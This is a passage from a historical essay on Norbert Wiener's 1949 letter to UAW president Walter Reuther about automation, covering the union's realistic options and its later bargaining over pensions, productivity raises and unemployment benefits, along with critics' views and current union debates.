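Writers on the responsibility of scientists and engineers usually prefer the missile letter. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* discusses it alongside President Eisenhower's concern about the military's growing influence. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) connects language models with Wiener's wartime work on prediction and cites the missile letter as evidence of his troubled conscience. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) instead quotes his books, which it places in a period when professional responsibility was becoming an issue. It also mentions that the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists in 1968.

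IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) treats the missile letter and the letter to Reuther as parts of one effort to alert the public. That was Wiener's purpose, but the letter to Reuther was private. It also argues that Wiener's stance in many ways "short-circuited" his career. Its example is his refusal of Defense Department grants, so the damage came from turning down the military rather than GE. He kept his post at MIT until he died in 1964.

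*The Feedback Loop and the Filtered Signal* (2026), a blog essay, compares the letter to Reuther with the AI company Anthropic's resistance to Pentagon pressure to militarise its models. Wiener's missile letter would be a closer match, since it too concerned military use. An individual who leaves a company is closer to Wiener's position in 1949. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites press reports about one such person, Jacob Coxon, who helped build AI at OpenAI and Anthropic and quit Anthropic in September 2026. The primer argues that mathematicians have to take the essential first steps themselves because nobody else can.

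In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that scientists are well placed to influence AI because they are close to it, and that they should work towards the version they want to live with. Wiener was trying to do something similar with his books and talks. But by refusing GE he gave up any say in what its engineers built, which was a real loss if the company would have listened.

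*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) defends collective refusal through civil clauses, which commit a whole research institution to peaceful work. Without such a clause, one scientist can turn down a military project and a colleague can accept it, which is roughly what happened at MIT in 1949. A civil clause could have kept Parsons's Air Force project out of MIT, though he already had an agreement with IBM and might have managed without the university. It would not have applied to GE's request, because the automatic factory was civilian work.

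## What Wiener asked of the union and what Reuther did

Wiener had offered to back the union if it chose either to help make the machines and keep the profits for labour, or to suppress the ideas behind them. He did not discuss what either policy would cost or whether a union had the power to carry it out.

The UAW could form a policy easily, since it had its own research staff and Wiener would explain the technology for free, but getting employers to follow the policy was much harder. The union's contract with General Motors made the methods and means of manufacturing "solely and exclusively the responsibility of the Corporation". During the strike of 1945–46, Reuther had tried to get a say in car prices, which were also a management decision, but his members went back to work with a raise and no promise on prices. In practice, he could bargain over the pay of a worker on a new machine but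 not over whether the company bought it.

### Could a union have built the machines?

The UAW could have afforded to develop a first machine. It had roughly a million members, so a levy of a dollar each would have raised about five times what the Air Force paid John Parsons to develop his milling machine. Turning a prototype into a business would have been harder. The engineers who designed ENIAC started a company to sell computers, but although they had customers, they ran short of money and sold the company to Remington Rand in early 1950.

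The union would certainly have been early to the computer field. In 1955 the field was still small enough that Computers and Automation's *Computer Directory* tried to list everyone its editors knew to be "really interested in computers", alongside their first guide to products and services for sale.

But Wiener was proposing that the union make the machines, and most of the gain from a labour-saving machine goes to the company that uses it. The $5,000 machine in the wage example costs 50 cents an hour to own and run and replaces a worker paid $1.50 an hour, so it saves the factory $20,000 over 20,000 hours. If the union made a 10% profit on the sale, its fund would get $500, while the members the machine replaced would lose $30,000 in wages. Reuther would also have had to justify the sale to those members.

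The union could have collected more by leasing the machine at, say, a dollar an hour, but a competitor would have undercut it unless patents prevented this. American law gave inventors one year after publication to apply for a patent, and "Machines Without Men" had described the general scheme in 1946. So by 1949 the union might have patented particular devices, but hardly the automatic factory itself. To make up for the lost wages, the union would have needed a share in the factories that used the machines, and Wiener did not suggest one.

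### Could it have suppressed them?

To suppress automation, Reuther would have needed influence over organisations where the UAW had no members. The main union at General Electric was the United Electrical Workers, whose leaders opposed Reuther within the CIO, and the two sides split permanently that November. The Air Force was paying for automatic machine tools at MIT, where Reuther had no members who could strike.

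Reuther's position in the car industry was better. The UAW represented the workers at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and in 1949 those companies faced little foreign competition. If the union had won the same restriction on machinery at all three, none of them could have used new machinery to undercut the others. But Reuther would probably have had to lead long strikes over machines that nobody had yet built, when his members wanted pensions.

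### The telegram and the later contacts

Reuther replied by telegram from Detroit on the afternoon of 17 August, writing to Wiener at South Tamworth, the New Hampshire village from which Wiener had sent his letter. In the short text, which Noble prints, Reuther said he was "deeply interested" and wanted to talk at the "earliest opportunity" after the Ford negotiations. He asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit but said nothing about making machines or suppressing them.

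The Ford talks lasted another six weeks. On the front page of its September newspaper, the UAW warned Ford to negotiate or be notified that the union was ending the contract. The other stories announced on that page were about Congress and the cost-of-living index. Ford agreed to the $100 pension at the end of September, which gave Reuther a few quieter months before Chrysler workers began a 104-day strike, also over pensions, in January 1950.

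The two men met, according to the guide to Wiener's papers, though it is unclear when or where, or whether they agreed on anything. Their correspondence continued until 1952, so Reuther did more than send one polite telegram. The American Institute of Physics's catalogue entry for the MIT collection, *Norbert Wiener papers, 1898-1966*, lists Reuther among the correspondents "prominently represented". Wiener is not on the equivalent list for Reuther's files, but this probably means little, because a union president had many more important correspondents.

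Wiener wrote to Reuther about the Korean War and the unions on 26 July 1950, a month after the fighting began. Reuther had just put forward his own plan in a pamphlet, *Total Peace Offensive*, which argued that the United States needed more than a military victory in Korea, and that only America had the material resources for "bold, constructive action" against fear and hatred. Wiener may have been replying to the pamphlet, but only the timing connects the two. The letter is also the obvious place to check whether he thought Korea was the war he had warned Reuther about.

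The war also gave Reuther less reason to hurry. *Report to the Membership* (Reuther, 1951) began with the fear and uncertainty people felt everywhere and the danger of a wider war. Factories were short of workers by then, and a union leader who warned workers that machines were about to take their jobs would have had trouble getting them to listen.

### Was the outreach a failure?

In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) praised Reuther and the people around him for a broad view of union leadership that he had not found in his first contacts. A later paper, which the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes at length, is gloomier. In it, Wiener fails to convince union officials that the problem is serious, comes away frustrated, and suspects that labour leaders have few tools to deal with it. His efforts "never resulted in the coordinated planning and struggle"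 that he thought necessary.

The two accounts mostly concern different years. The paper places the frustrating contacts "early in the postwar period", which matches the two men Wiener approached in the mid-1940s, before he wrote to Reuther. He praised Reuther in the years after the telegram. The remark about planning seems to cover the whole period, but it does not contradict the praise, because Wiener admired how Reuther thought about the problem and did not claim that they had carried out a programme together.

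Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether Wiener had tried very hard. One thought he had only written to two or three union officials, which hardly counted as networking, and noted that he never lobbied politicians. That understates his effort, since he met Reuther and they wrote to each other over three years. But it is fair to say that Wiener, though he had a good argument, had no organisation or staff behind him when he asked the union to change its priorities.

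Wiener also took the subject beyond the unions, lecturing in Madras and Delhi in 1953 on what the automatic factory could mean for India. The country had excellent scientists and an unlimited supply of unskilled labour, but few skilled technicians. He suggested that it might go straight to automatic factories, which need a small number of highly trained people, and so avoid the misery of industrial Manchester or Chicago. He had heard that Nehru, the prime minister, was interested. Wiener admitted that the plan might do more harm than good.

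The proposal is surprising because Wiener had warned Reuther about factories without employees. He made it because he thought misery comes from unemployment but "even more" from a sheer lack of goods. Reuther held a similar view.

### What the union did about automation

In *Labor Day Address*, Reuther called automation and the peaceful use of the atom "the new tools of economic abundance". He argued that people had always fought over how to divide scarce goods, and that communists had built their doctrine on that fight. With enough for everyone, he thought, unions and managers could cooperate in producing wealth and sharing it. He also thought the companies needed well-paid workers as customers. He liked to tell a story about touring an automated Ford engine plant in Cleveland, where a company official teased him that the machines would pay no union dues and he replied that they would not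 buy Fords either.

The union shared in the gains mainly through the annual improvement factor, a fixed yearly raise meant to reflect rising productivity. It began at three cents an hour in the General Motors contract of May 1948 and rose to four cents in the five-year contract of 1950. In return, the union accepted new methods. The contract said that a rising standard of living depended on technological progress and on "a cooperative attitude on the part of all parties" towards it.

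Workers who kept their jobs did well, because the four-cent raise, 2.5% on a wage of $1.60, came every year on top of cost-of-living adjustments. Those who lost their jobs got nothing from it, and the contract didn't protect employment, which depended on car sales. If output per worker rises by 2.5% a year, the company has to sell 2.5% more cars each year to keep the same number of people working the same hours.

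By the mid-1950s the union was giving automation much more attention. It prepared a report on the subject for a bargaining conference in November 1954 and published it in 1955. The conference welcomed technological progress and called for policies to ensure that people benefited from it. When Reuther testified to Congress in October 1955, he spoke of a four-day week, longer holidays and earlier retirement.

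That June he had also won supplementary unemployment benefits at Ford. The company paid five cents into a trust fund for every hour worked, and the fund topped up laid-off workers' state benefits. Together the two payments equaled about 65% of take-home pay for the first four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more. The fund paid each worker at most $25 a week.

The fund can handle an ordinary slump, when a company lays off a modest share of its workers and later calls them back. A man who works 2,000 hours a year brings the fund $100. One who draws the maximum for 26 weeks takes out $650, so the fund needs six or seven people at work for each person it fully supports. On the engine-block line that Reuther described to Congress, the 41 remaining workers would bring in $4,100 a year, while the 76 no longer on the line could draw $49,400. Contributions from the rest of the company could cover the difference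 for one line, but not if every line lost workers on that scale.

The benefit also ran out too soon for someone whose job had gone for good. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article from the time, reported that in early 1954 a fifth of the workers collecting unemployment compensation had used up their benefits after 26 weeks. It warned that labour would lose its power to press its demands unless it met automation with measures "equal to the magnitude of the new technology". One of its examples was General Electric, where modernisation had cut wages from 47% of the cost of sales in 1947 to 36% in 1952. The company was growing, so the lower share does not show how many people lost their jobs.

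The trust fund is the closest the UAW came to Wiener's "organization dedicated to the benefit of labor". Wiener wanted to fill his fund with profits from the machines, so it would have grown as they spread. Ford instead paid into the UAW's fund for each hour worked, so the fund's income fell as machines replaced workers and more of them needed the money.

There is no good reason to credit Wiener with this policy. General Motors had agreed to the improvement factor fifteen months before he wrote to Reuther, and the idea had come from the company's president, Charles Wilson. The unemployment benefits grew out of an older union demand for a guaranteed annual wage, which the steelworkers had made during the war. Wiener may have sharpened Reuther's interest in automation, but by 1954 Reuther had seen automation for himself at the Cleveland engine plant.

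### The case against Reuther

Some of Reuther's critics on the left worked in the plants. James Boggs, a Chrysler worker in Detroit, argued in *The American Revolution* (1963) that the union had let the companies run production as they pleased in exchange for pensions and other benefits. He thought workers could not stop automation and that society would have to give people a decent life whether or not anyone needed their labour, a much broader commitment than 26 weeks of benefits.

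In *Progress without People*, Noble complains that unions stopped resisting because they had come to believe in progress. He traces this belief to the economist David Ricardo, who sympathised with the machine-breakers of his day but thought they were mistaken. Ricardo argued that workers might lose some of their jobs if they accepted machinery, but would lose all of them to more advanced competitors if they refused it. Noble answers that accepting machinery no longer saves the jobs either, because a company brings in the new equipment, becomes more competitive, and then moves the work somewhere cheaper.

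This fits the 1980s better than Reuther's time. In 1949 the American car companies were not about to move production across the world, and Ricardo's argument was also weak because few outside competitors could take the business. The UAW therefore had more room to slow the adoption of machines than later unions did, and the General Motors contract shows that it agreed to cooperate instead. Noble's charge holds to that extent. He is less convincing when he treats the decision as a failure of nerve or imagination, because Reuther got a great deal in return and most of his members never lost their jobs to a machine.

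New York's newspaper typographers resisted automation, partly because their union's membership differed from the UAW's. The UAW was an industrial union that included assemblers, machinists, electricians and janitors. A new machine might threaten the jobs of five members in a hundred while the other 95 got a raise, and some of the electricians would get better work maintaining it. The typographers all did the same job, so a computer that set type threatened nearly all of them. That gave them a strong reason to stand together, and they could stop a newspaper from appearing the next morning.

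The New York printers held out for years. In 1974 they let the papers automate in return for lifetime job guarantees, a much better deal for the individual worker than anything in the Ford contract. The deal did not save the trade, because the publishers did not need to replace printers who retired. Several New York papers had also closed by then. Strikes were only one of several causes, but Ricardo had warned of this sort of outcome.

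### The letter in union arguments today

Portside's *Why trade unions should fund automation* (2018) takes up Wiener's phrase about stealing a march. It predicts that a new wave of automation, driven by AI, will hit places where unions are still strong and workers who are starting to organise. It therefore argues that unions should put the movement's money into shaping the technology so that workers can use it for their own purposes.

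Wiener wanted the union to go into the business itself and earn the profits. The article treats this as something like a robot tax, but the two are not quite the same, because a government collects a tax from whoever owns the machines. Portside's proposal differs from both in that it aims to influence which machines get built. That avoids the problem of trying to replace $30,000 in wages with a $500 profit. A union that paid for a tool to make a nurse's or a mechanic's job easier could succeed even if the tool never made any money, as long as employers bought it. But employers might still prefer a cheaper tool that replaced the worker.

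Other unions have gone back to bargaining over the machines directly. In February 2025, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated terminals. They won a say over equipment, which the UAW's contract with General Motors had left to the company.
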